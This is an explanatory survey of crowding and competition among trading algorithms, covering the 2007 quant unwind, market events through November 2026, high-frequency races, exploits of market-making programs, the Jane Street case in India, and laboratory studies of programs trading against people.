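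Goldman denied that the $2 billion injection was a rescue and called it a good investment, American Banker's *$2 Billion Injection for Goldman Fund* reported. It was a good investment in the short run, since the fund gained 12% in the week after the new money arrived, according to InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007). Investors who had been in the fund since the start of August did much worse, because a 30% loss followed by a 12% gain leaves a loss of about 22%. That is close to the 23% loss that Financial Advisor's *Goldman's quant unit rebuilt on lessons learned in 2007 meltdown* gives for the whole month. Goldman later blamed leverage and too many copycat managers making the same trades.

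Holding positions turned out to be right in August 2007, but on Wednesday evening nobody could be sure whether the selling would last another day or several more weeks. In 1998, LTCM had run short of capital while its positions were still losing money. A fund's ability to hold on depended heavily on its lenders and spare cash, so surviving the week in good shape is only modest evidence of better judgement.

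### What the funds had failed to model

The funds' price forecasts were still roughly right at the end of the week. Their mistake was to underestimate how many rivals held the same positions with borrowed money. Khandani and Lo illustrate the difference with a deliberately useless strategy, in which many large funds buy stocks with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even numbers. If one fund has to close its portfolio quickly, all the others lose money. The same thing happens if the strategy is excellent, so better forecasts of company profits or share prices would not have protected the funds.

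Much of the overlap was predictable, because the funds studied the same historical data, which contained the same published signals, and many used the same commercial software to measure risk and construct portfolios. But each fund could see only its own positions, and the past returns used to fit risk models included no comparable unwind of stock portfolios. The funds also bought stocks that had fallen and sold stocks that had risen, which reduced everyday price swings and made markets look safer than they were. They then used the low volatility to justify more leverage.

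Khandani and Lo wrote in their first paper that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. They withdrew this claim a year later because they had come to think even the people directly involved may not have understood the wider situation. The failure was as much human as mechanical, because people chose the leverage, the data and the software, and at Goldman people decided to cut risk and raise new money. Some of the selling elsewhere probably followed preset rules for limiting losses. Such a rule is sensible for a single fund, but it worsens everyone's losses when many similar funds follow it at once.

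Even a fund that understood the danger would have had a reason to borrow heavily. With leverage of 4 instead of 8, the simulated strategy would have earned half as much in 2006, and its manager might have lost clients to rivals that borrowed more, long before August 2007. Khandani and Lo compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. All the funds would be safer if they all borrowed less, but each can earn more by borrowing heavily while the others hold back, so an agreement to borrow less would probably collapse. This may be one reason quantitative funds have suffered further unwinds since then, even though the whole industry knew about the first.

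## Crowded strategies since 2007

After August 2007, quantitative funds knew that they could lose heavily because of positions they couldn't see, but it was less clear what they could do about it. Stein (2009) argued in *Presidential Address* that crowding and leverage may prevent markets from growing more efficient as professionals replace amateurs. Crowding is worst for strategies Stein calls "unanchored", which aren't based on an estimate of an asset's value. A trader following one can't tell how many others are entering the same trade.

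An investor who thinks a share is worth $110 stops buying when the price reaches $110, however many others are buying. A momentum trader buys because the price has risen, and cannot tell from the rise alone whether it came from good news or from other momentum traders.

Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $110, but most investors react slowly and the price has reached only $104. Each momentum fund buys enough to raise the price by 75 cents, which would bring it to $110 if eight funds took part. Suppose, though, that the number taking part is equally likely to be four or twelve. With four, the price stops at $107. With twelve, it rises to $113, and the funds lose money when it falls back. Each fund acted sensibly, since the price was right on average.

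Stein argued that each fund borrows the amount that suits it best, ignoring the damage its forced sales would do to others, so funds together borrow too much. He thought capital rules might sometimes help.

### Measuring a crowd

Funds that buy the same stocks at the same time should make those stocks move together. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, used this to measure how many traders are following momentum. They rank stocks by their returns over about a year and take the biggest winners and the biggest losers. They remove movements that industry, size or valuation would explain, calculate how closely the stocks in each group moved together during that year, and average the two results. The measure picks up anyone who trades like a momentum fund, whether human or machine.

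Lou and Polk compared the most crowded fifth of their sample period with the least crowded fifth. After crowded times, a typical momentum strategy returned 12.7% less over the first year and another 13% less over the second. The strategy was also more volatile and more prone to large losses. When few traders were following momentum, its profits didn't reverse, which suggests that those traders were correcting prices that had moved too little.

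Lou and Polk's checks make it more likely that crowding is the cause. The measure predicted nothing from 1927 to 1964, when institutions owned few shares and hardly anyone ran such strategies professionally. After 1980, the reversal was much stronger in stocks that institutions owned heavily. They also built the same measure for value investing, which buys cheap stocks, and found that high readings preceded higher returns. Value investors make cheap stocks less cheap by buying them, which weakens the signal they trade on, whereas momentum traders strengthen their signal as they trade.

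Lou and Polk accept that some unknown risk could still explain the pattern. The evidence also comes from few separate episodes, because the most crowded fifth of a roughly fifty-year sample covers only about ten years, and each result takes two years to observe.

Researchers can observe crowding more directly in the shareholdings that large investment managers in the United States must publish every quarter. Antón and Polk used such disclosures in *Connected Stocks* (2014) and found that stocks owned by many of the same mutual funds later moved together more than their other similarities would explain. Some of these shared movements then reversed, and a trader could have profited from the reversal. Brown, Howard and Lundblad studied hedge funds' holdings in *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (2022) and found that funds with more exposure to crowded stocks lost more when the industry was in trouble.

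The disclosures can be 45 days old and leave out short positions, so they are of little use for tracking a fund that replaces its portfolio every few days. Prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and hold their positions, can see a fund's long and short positions daily, and they tell clients which positions are crowded. Funds therefore have much better information about how their positions overlap than they had in 2007.

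A fund can't tell from that information when to leave. In Lou and Polk's theoretical model, momentum trading pushes prices too far even when traders know exactly how much money is following the strategy, because they don't cut back enough to offset it. Lou and Polk also point out that momentum may become more profitable for a while as the crowd grows. A manager who leaves early would then trail rivals who stay, the same difficulty that kept funds borrowing before August 2007.

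### Unwinds from 2018 to 2025

Quantitative stock funds did poorly from 2018 to 2020, but crowding was probably not the main cause. Many of them favoured cheap stocks. *Reports of Value's Death May Be Greatly Exaggerated* (Arnott, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) puts the loss on a standard long-short value strategy at 55% between 2007 and mid-2020, and attributes it mainly to cheap stocks becoming even cheaper relative to expensive ones. If too many funds had been buying cheap stocks, the valuation gap should have narrowed. Withdrawals may have made the losses worse by forcing funds to sell. AQR's assets fell by more than a third from their 2018 peak.

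The Chinese losses of February 2024 look much more like those of August 2007. Many Chinese quantitative funds owned shares in very small companies and hedged them by selling futures on indexes of larger ones. Some of these market-neutral products had positions of up to about four times their capital. When small stocks fell, state-backed investors supported the market by buying funds that held mostly large companies, so the hedges gained less than the shares lost. A fund with leverage of four loses 40% of its capital if its shares fall 10 percentage points more than the index it sold. Funds that had to cut their positions then sold small stocks, pushing prices down further.

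Chinese officials also intervened directly. On 19 February, the quantitative manager Lingjun sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares, about $360 million, within a minute of the market's opening, and the exchanges barred it from trading for three days. A model could have learned little from past prices about how the government would respond to such a crisis.

Goldman Sachs's prime brokerage estimated that quantitative stock funds gradually lost roughly 4% from early June to late July 2025. Shares in weak companies that many funds had sold short rose sharply, and some popular momentum positions fell. No day was comparable to 8 August 2007, and without a sudden break it is hard to distinguish an unwind from a period when the signals did badly.

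### October and November 2026

Systematic funds, which trade by model, had near-record returns in September 2026, according to Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September*. In October, investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and hedge funds sold the technology shares that many of them owned. In the five trading days from 8 to 14 October, they sold, on balance, as much AI-related stock as they had bought since the start of 2025.

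The clearest signs of an unwind came on 15 October. *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”，量化基金遭遇8月以来最惨一日* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports Goldman's data for that morning. By 10:30am, the momentum strategy was down 3.4 standard deviations. The stocks that hedge funds most commonly owned had fallen and those they most commonly sold short had risen, as they would in an unwind. The day before, systematic funds had been the best-performing group among Goldman's clients, up 21.7% for the year. They ended 15 October with a loss of 3.7 standard deviations, their worst day since August.

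Reports of quantitative funds' losses for the whole month seem to disagree, mainly because they cover different funds. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* gives figures from Goldman's prime brokerage. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* uses preliminary indices from the research firm PivotalPath, and Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds decline 1.4% in October as technology selloff hits performance* uses those of the data firm HFR. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) gives the Chinese figures, which China Merchants Futures compiled.

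| Data from | Funds covered | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Systematic funds | −3.6% |
| Goldman Sachs | Stock funds run by human judgment | −3.5% |
| PivotalPath | Market-neutral stock funds, whether human or quantitative | −2.48% |
| HFR | Systematic funds in the macro category | −0.1% |
| China Merchants Futures | Chinese market-neutral quantitative funds | −3% to −5% |
| China Merchants Futures | Chinese long-only quantitative funds | more than −10% in all six strategies |

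Goldman's daily reports describe its systematic group as long-short stock funds. HFR's systematic group consists largely of trend followers, which trade futures on bonds, currencies and commodities as well as on stock indexes, and so were less exposed to a fall in technology shares. The average loss across both groups would be about 1% if the HFR group made up three-quarters of the total, and about 1.9% if each made up half. Goldman's figure is the most relevant to crowding in stocks, although it covers only the bank's own clients.

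PivotalPath's market-neutral index had its worst October on record, but a month that bad occurs about once a year on average. The loss was in the bottom tenth of monthly returns over the past ten years.

The large Chinese losses mostly reflect the fall in the market. Long-only funds don't sell short, and their results depend heavily on the index they follow. Funds that followed the CSI 300, an index of large companies, lost 11% in that index's worst month in more than a decade. All six strategies did worse than their benchmarks, but the largest shortfall was 4.4 percentage points. That shortfall and the losses of the market-neutral funds are better evidence of crowding. For the whole year, funds that followed the CSI 2000, an index of small companies, still beat it by 18.5 percentage points.

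In October, funds run by human judgment lost almost exactly as much as systematic funds, according to Goldman's data. It was the first month since the bank began tracking them in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) quotes Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management as saying that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

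According to Goldman, there was no day from the pandemic until the end of 2025 when human-run stock funds, systematic funds and multistrategy funds each lost more than 0.8%. It counted three such days in 2026 by mid-October. The third, 15 October, may not qualify, because reports differ on whether the human-run funds lost 0.9% or 0.5%. But on 22 October all three groups lost more than 1%, Hedgeweek reported in *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*.

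Marco Laicini of Goldman described the three days as "once in five years" events that had happened within ten months, and concluded that the industry's models underestimate extreme risk. If such days came independently and once every five years, the chance of three in ten months would be about 1 in 1,500. Goldman's chief financial officer had described the losses of August 2007 in similar terms. Nineteen years later, funds had far more data on crowding, but apparently still greatly underestimated how often they would all lose money together.

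The funds lost less this time than in 2007, when some large quantitative funds lost 20% to 30% within days. Lower leverage may be one reason. The positions of Goldman's clients averaged 310% of their capital in mid-October 2026, compared with 800% in Khandani and Lo's simulated fund. These are different groups of funds, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some funds also did much worse than average. The bottom tenth of all hedge funds lost an average of 13.2% in October, according to HFR.

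Some quantitative managers avoided the losses. D.E. Shaw's Composite fund gained 0.7% in October and was up 16% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026), and Renaissance also made money. Returns alone can't show whether they recognised the crowded trades and stayed out of them or just held different stocks.

Prices had rebounded within days in August 2007, but in 2026 the losses continued. Hedge funds of all kinds lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November and were down about 4% for the month by then, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. Peter Callahan, another Goldman analyst, had already argued that similar selling in July was only about positions, while October's came with real doubts about how companies would pay for their AI spending.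 Crowding probably made the fall faster and spread it to other stocks, but some of the losses came from investors changing their minds about what AI companies were worth.

By November, some of the selling came from volatility-control funds, which all follow the same rule of adjusting their holdings to keep their risk steady. If such a fund aims for 10% volatility and the market's volatility rises from 10% to 20%, it sells half its shares, whatever it expects prices to do next. These funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. Goldman's traders forecast that trend-following funds would sell another $68 billion over the next five trading days. If a bank can estimate a fund's sales a week ahead, so can rivals, who can sell first and buy back at a lower price, so a strategically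 competent trader would try to be less predictable.

### Whether shared AI models increase the overlap

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025) that firms relying on the same AI models or data could take increasingly similar positions and react in the same way under stress. The funds of 2007 had much the same problem because they relied on the same published signals and commercial risk software. A shared AI model could be worse in one respect, because a supplier's update might change many firms' forecasts on the same day, and none of them would know how many others used the model.

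The opposing argument is that AI makes it cheap for a firm to build its own model. A small firm that once had to copy a published formula can now test thousands of ideas on unusual data, so it has less reason to trade like everyone else. Minghui Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbeek give this some support in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2024). They fitted more than a thousand machine-learning models to predict stock returns, varying choices such as the algorithm and the training method. The variation in returns due to these choices was larger than the ordinary statistical uncertainty about any one model's returns.

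But models with different average returns can still lose money on the same day. All the models that Gu and colleagues compared relied mainly on momentum, liquidity and volatility, so funds that built their models separately could all lose money if momentum stocks fell. Making models easier to build reduces overlap only if funds use them to find different sources of profit, and the easiest sources to find are the ones that appear in every fund's data.

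The losses of October 2026 don't show whether using the same AI supplier leads firms to take similar positions. Funds run by people lost as much as systematic ones, and enthusiasm for AI companies is enough to explain why both owned the same shares. A better test would compare the positions of firms that share an AI supplier with those of firms that don't, before and during a period of market stress. Regulators could require firms to provide that information, but the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

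## Order-level records of algorithms competing and being exploited

Exchanges record the time and price of every order, which is far more detail than funds' monthly returns give. Researchers can sometimes use these records to see how one trader responded to another. Courts and regulators have also reconstructed several cases trade by trade, including some in which people beat trading algorithms.

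### The race to trade on stale prices

Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 at $500.01. S&P 500 futures then jump in Chicago, and the fund's shares are now worth $500.05. Until the market maker cancels the offer, anyone can buy at $500.01 and make four cents a share. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges, which process messages one at a time in order of arrival. Suppose the market maker and four rivals all see the futures jump at the same instant and react equally fast. The market maker sends a cancellation and each rival sends an order to buy. The messages arrive in random order, so four times in five a rival gains at the market maker's expense, even though all five firms understood the news equally well. Market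 makers cover these losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

Budish and his colleagues propose holding auctions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The market maker would then usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the rivals would bid against one another until the price reached about $500.05, and being first would earn nothing.

Competition erodes most trading profits, but it hasn't eroded those from trading S&P 500 futures against the matching fund, which were worth about $75 million a year. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit per opportunity hardly changed. A set of slides on the research, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, describes that profit as looking like a "constant". Firms had to be faster to win, but each new jump in prices created another opportunity of about the same value.

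Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because a failed order never changes the order book. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy and cancellations that came too late.

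For the average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22% of trading volume, or 44% under the broadest definition they tried. The average race was worth about £2, or a little over £1,000 a day for each company's shares. About 20% of races had lost money one second later, which makes them much safer than Medallion's bets, barely half of which reportedly win.

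An investor trading $1 million of shares outside the races pays about $53 toward the racers' profits. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading against market makers' quotes by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The $5 billion figure is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

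A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so nobody could win these races by hand. All the competing programs can identify the right move, so the winner doesn't need a better forecast or plan than the losers. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's and won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

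Six firms won 82% of the races, and they mostly traded against quotes from firms outside the group. Their advantage is durable, but it comes largely from microwave links, specialised chips and computers placed next to the exchange's own. People planned and built all of that over several years, so any strategic competence here belongs mostly to the engineers and their managers.

### Large orders and the traders who look for them

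When an execution program splits a large order, the pieces can form a pattern. If the program sells 2,000 shares every minute, a rival who notices after ten minutes can guess that more sales are coming.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) models what rivals can do when they know that a trader has to sell, as some funds may have had to in August 2007. The rivals sell too, pushing the price down further, and buy back once the distressed trader has finished. Suppose a share costs $20 and every 100,000 shares sold lower its price by 10 cents. A fund that sells a million shares alone gets an average of $19.50. If a predator first sells 500,000 shares, at an average of $19.75, the fund's average falls to $19. The fund's sale takes the price down to $18.50, and the predator then buys back at an average of $18.75. The predator gains $500,000, which equals the fund's extra loss.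 In the model, a trader can also profit by pushing a weakened rival into such a sale.

Van Kervel and Menkveld looked for similar behaviour in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2019), using orders that four large institutions placed in Swedish stocks. High-frequency traders at first took the other side of an order, as market makers would, which made the order cheaper to complete. If it continued, they eventually built positions on the same side as the institution, mainly when the institution turned out to be well informed. Getting rid of an unwanted short position wouldn't explain why a market maker would go on to build a long one. The traders seem to have inferred from the earlier pieces of the order that more was coming, although some may have been reacting to the same news as the institution.

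This is one of the clearest cases of machines changing their behavior in response to an opponent within a single order. The range of behavior is still small, since a program that estimates the chance of further buying and follows a fixed rule could do the same.

The institutions adapted too. Van Kervel and Menkveld's results suggest that institutions weighed the profit from trading quickly on what they knew against the risk of detection. Brokers also made execution programs randomly vary the size and timing of the pieces of an order, and sent some pieces to dark pools, private venues that don't display orders. Traders at the Royal Bank of Canada found that when they split an order among several exchanges, the pieces reached the nearest exchange first, and prices at the others moved away before the remaining pieces arrived. The bank's staff wrote a program called Thor that delayed some pieces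 so that all of them arrived almost simultaneously, as Michael Lewis recounts in *Flash Boys* (2014). Staff had to notice the losses and work out the cause themselves, because the old program would have kept splitting orders in the same way.

### People who fooled trading programs

In 2007 two Norwegian day traders independently noticed a weakness in a program that the broker Timber Hill used to make markets on the Oslo exchange. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in their case, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), doesn't name them, but Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. In some thinly traded shares, the program raised both its buying and selling prices whenever somebody bought from it, no matter how few shares. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according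 to Information Age.

Suppose the program offers to buy at 100 kroner and sell at 101, and raises both prices by half a krone after each sale. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then makes four purchases of 10 shares each. The program now offers to buy at 102.50. If the trader can sell everything back at that price, the profit is about 1,500 kroner before fees. In practice the program lowered its prices as the traders sold, so they got less for the last shares and occasionally lost money.

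Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances and the other with 30, between November 2007 and March 2008. The two made about 400,000 kroner (then roughly $75,000) before fees. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March its head of surveillance halted trading in one of the shares. Two expert witnesses told the court that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would have understood it and adjusted. The program could not do this, and its weakness lasted more than four months.

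In 2010 a district court gave both men suspended prison sentences for market manipulation. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecution's appeal in May 2012. The Supreme Court found that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on misleading signals, but that the law doesn't punish everything its wording covers. By then other traders in Norway saw the pair as Robin Hood figures, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

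The case is good evidence that people could learn a machine's rule and exploit it before the machine or its owner responded. But the sums were small, few others traded the shares, and a simple check on the size of each trade would have removed the weakness. The program may also have made money overall, since the days when it earned its spread as a market maker would not have led to a court case.

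Spoofers mislead other traders in a different way, by placing orders they intend to cancel before they are filled, which gives a false impression of supply or demand. Programs that predict prices from the order book are natural targets, because the false orders become part of their input. US law has explicitly banned spoofing since 2010. In 2016 Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who had worked from his parents' house, pleaded guilty to spoofing in S&P 500 futures. Prosecutions like this show that spoofing can work on sophisticated opponents, but they are a poor guide to how often it works, because they leave out spoofers who lost money and gave up.

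### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A few shares briefly traded for a cent. In their joint report, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced much of the fall to a mutual fund company selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its trading program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

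The rule makes the program sell less when trading is light, but it also makes the program sell more when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders soon began doing this rapidly among themselves. If this raises volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program's sales rise from 900 to 2,700, although nobody new wants to buy. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes before the exchange's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

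In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every trade in these futures on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell, so it is unlikely that these traders set off the crash by suddenly altering their behaviour. Some of the fastest programs in the market therefore kept trading as usual through the half-hour crash, whereas a human seller would probably have stopped to ask why prices were collapsing.

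The cause of the crash is still disputed. US authorities later said that Sarao's orders contributed to it, but some economists doubt the orders mattered much. Even so, the account of the selling program shows how programs can together cause a crash when each follows its rules correctly.

On 1 August 2012, a single program at the trading firm Knight Capital went wrong and the staff couldn't stop it quickly. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out customers' orders. On the eighth, instructions meant for the new code activated an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. This function kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' requests.

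While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them too.

Other traders could profit from Knight's program just by accepting its prices, without having to outwit it. The program had no way to detect that it was losing money, and the people supervising it took far too long to understand the problem. A firm that relies on machine speed can lose most of its capital before anyone works out what is wrong.

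### The Indian case against Jane Street

In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. The allegations concern options on the index, which are contracts whose value at expiry depends on the index's level. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the regulator's case, which centres on 17 January 2024.

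That morning, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the banks' shares and futures. SEBI alleges that this supported the index and misled people trading options. Meanwhile, the firm built options positions that would gain if the index fell. These were equivalent to 321 billion rupees of shares, or 7.3 times its purchases. In the afternoon it sold nearly all of the shares and futures at a loss, which SEBI says pushed the index down. The firm made 7.35 billion rupees that day, nearly $90 million. The options market was an attractive target because its turnover, in comparable terms, was 353 times that of the banks' shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded shares in all three of the largest banks.

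Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trading as ordinary arbitrage between the options and the shares. Its lawyer told the tribunal hearing the case that the banks' shares moved independently of its trades and rose when it was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The firm also argues that earlier surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI staff found no manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). Those surveillance reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes the day SEBI chose as its main example.

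Some of SEBI's evidence is weak. SEBI adds up the price change at each of Jane Street's trades and finds that the firm pushed ICICI Bank's shares up by 1,653 rupees, on a morning when they traded at about 990 rupees and fell slightly. Any trader who buys immediately at the higher of the two quoted prices would score highly on this measure, because each purchase that follows someone else's sale counts as a rise, even if the price then drops straight back. The size of the options position is better evidence. In a simple arbitrage, it would be about equal to the position on the other side, but it was 7.3 times as large, which needs another explanation.

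If SEBI is right, the strategy was more like planning than anything in the speed races, because Jane Street accepted a loss in one market to change its opponents' beliefs in another. The published evidence doesn't show how much of the strategy came from the programs and how much from the staff. SEBI began its inquiry in April 2024 after the press reported on a lawsuit in which Jane Street itself had accused a rival, Millennium, of using its secret Indian options strategy.

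Jane Street made about $4.3 billion from Indian trading between January 2023 and March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. SEBI alleges that 48.4 billion rupees of its gains, about $503 million at the exchange rate of October 2026, were unlawful. It barred the firm from trading until it deposited that sum. Jane Street made the deposit but had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026. The firm wants records that identify the traders on the other side of its orders, and SEBI calls the amount of data requested "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). On 21 October the tribunal hearing Jane Street's appeal heard the last arguments about access to these records and reserved its decision, Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported. SEBI told the tribunal that it was still investigating, so no one has yet ruled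 on whether the trades were manipulation.

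## Laboratory and simulated markets

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the value of the asset being traded and can calculate how much each trader should earn. On a real exchange, nobody knows exactly what an asset is worth, and staff can repair a losing program overnight. Programs in a laboratory market usually get no help during a session, so their results are easier to separate from their designers' later work. The experimenter can also rerun the same market with different traders, which helps to separate skill from luck.

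Most of these experiments use a continuous double auction, the system behind most large exchanges. Buyers and sellers can post prices at any time, and a trade takes place whenever the highest bid reaches the lowest offer. The experimenter gives each trader a private limit. For example, a buyer can redeem a unit for $12, and a seller's unit costs $8. If they trade at $9.50, the buyer makes $2.50 and the seller $1.50. If market supply and demand balance at $10, each would have made $2 at that price. A trader's efficiency is actual profit divided by this equilibrium profit, which is 125% for the buyer and 75% for the seller.

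A market can work well even if none of its traders are clever. In 1993 Gode and Sunder tested programs that named random prices and followed only one rule, never to trade at a loss. The programs captured about 99% of the available gains, roughly as much as people did, according to a survey by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*. The computer scientist Dave Cliff later showed that random traders fail to find the right price under other common patterns of supply and demand. Even so, a market's overall efficiency is a poor guide to its traders' ability, and how they divide the profit is a better one.

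### Programs against people

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports the first experiments of this kind in which people traded with programs. Each market had six people and six programs, with three buyers and three sellers in each group.

The experiments used two kinds of program. One, called ZIP, keeps a profit margin and adjusts it as other traders' prices change. The other uses recent trades to estimate how likely each price is to succeed, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. If its limit as a buyer is $12 and it estimates that bids of $9, $10 and $11 have a 40%, 70% and 90% chance of success, the expected profits are $1.20, $1.40 and $0.90, so it bids $10. The programs waited about a second between actions, or five seconds in one experiment, so that people had a chance to trade with them.

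The programs beat the people in all six experiments. Their average efficiency was 102.6%, compared with 87.6% for the people, according to *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review that Cliff co-wrote for the UK government. That is a lead of about 17%, but the review's average profits imply 41%, and Bao and colleagues put it at about 20%, so it is clearer that the programs did better than by how much. An efficiency above 100% means the programs took some of the profit that people would have made at the balancing price. Prices also stayed far from the balancing price, which was surprising because markets of only people or only programs had reached it.

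A decade later, De Luca and Cliff repeated the test in four half-hour experiments, reported in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*. ZIP programs made 5% more than people in one experiment and 11% more in another. A newer program, GDX, made 36% and 35% more in the other two. GDX compares the profit from trading a unit now with the profit from saving it for later. Both programs ran at the same speed, so speed doesn't explain why GDX did better. Looking ahead seems to have raised profits substantially, although two experiments per program is very little evidence. The human opponents were also weak, since none had traded electronically for a living.

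Later results were less favourable to the machines. Bao and colleagues describe experiments by Peng and others in which people beat fast ZIP programs in every kind of market except one with equal numbers of people and programs on each side. When fast programs were the only sellers, prices approached equilibrium from below. If no trade happens for a while, a ZIP program moves its price toward the other side's. Fast programs do this every second or so, so a buyer facing fast sellers can profit just by waiting. Slower ZIP programs did better than people or fast programs when they faced little competition on their own side of the market.

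In another experiment in the survey, people generally earned less than programs but sometimes did better in crashes. The programs' advantage was therefore clearest in simple markets with stable rules. In those markets, the advantage could also come entirely at people's expense or leave them no better off. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) replaced some human traders with programs that posted limit orders. Total gains from trade rose, but the increase went to the programs.

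### What people do when they expect machines

People may also trade differently because they think a machine is present. A standard experiment for studying this uses an asset that pays a random dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 in each of 15 rounds and is then worthless. The average dividend is 24, so the asset is worth 15 × 24 = 360 at the start and 120 with five rounds left. Traders know all this, yet prices typically rise far above the asset's value and then crash.

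Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, ran experimental markets with groups of six men. They told 12 groups that all the traders were human, and another 12 that a program might be taking part. No program traded in any of these 24 markets. A third set of 12 markets did include a program, so the warning that one might be taking part was true. Bubbles were clearly smaller in the groups that thought a program might be present.

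Farjam and Kirchkamp could only speculate about the reason. The participants may have expected a program to be more rational than a person, which would make it harder to resell an overpriced asset. They may also have found trading against a machine less exciting.

Grossklags and Schmidt put trading programs into 12 of 18 markets. Prices were more accurate than in all-human markets when people knew about the programs, and less accurate when they didn't. Two other studies in the survey by Bao and colleagues found that telling people about programs had little or no effect on prices. Still, a program that beats people who think they are trading with one another may do less well once they know they are trading against a program.

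In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) let participants start, stop and replace trading programs while also trading by hand. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* reports that bubbles were as large and frequent as in markets with only manual trading, and that flash crashes occurred in the early rounds.

### Programs that learn not to compete

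The programs in these experiments followed methods that researchers had written. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) instead simulated traders that had to learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

Their market extends Kyle's model, in which a market maker can't tell an informed trader's orders from uninformed ones. Each round has a new asset, which pays out and expires when the round ends. Two or more informed traders know exactly what it will pay, whereas Kyle's model has only one. Noise traders place the uninformed orders, buying or selling at random. A third group ignores news and buys more as the price falls below the asset's average value. The market maker's price balances matching the asset's true value against avoiding a large inventory.

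Suppose good news makes the asset worth $12 more than average, and every 1,000 shares that the informed traders buy raise the price by $1. Ignoring noise, two competing traders will each buy 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, so each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. If each bought only 3,000 shares, the price would rise by $6 and each would make $18,000. But either trader could then buy 4,500 instead and make $20,250, while the other's profit fell to $13,500. Two traders who each maximise the current round's profit will therefore return to buying 4,000 shares each.

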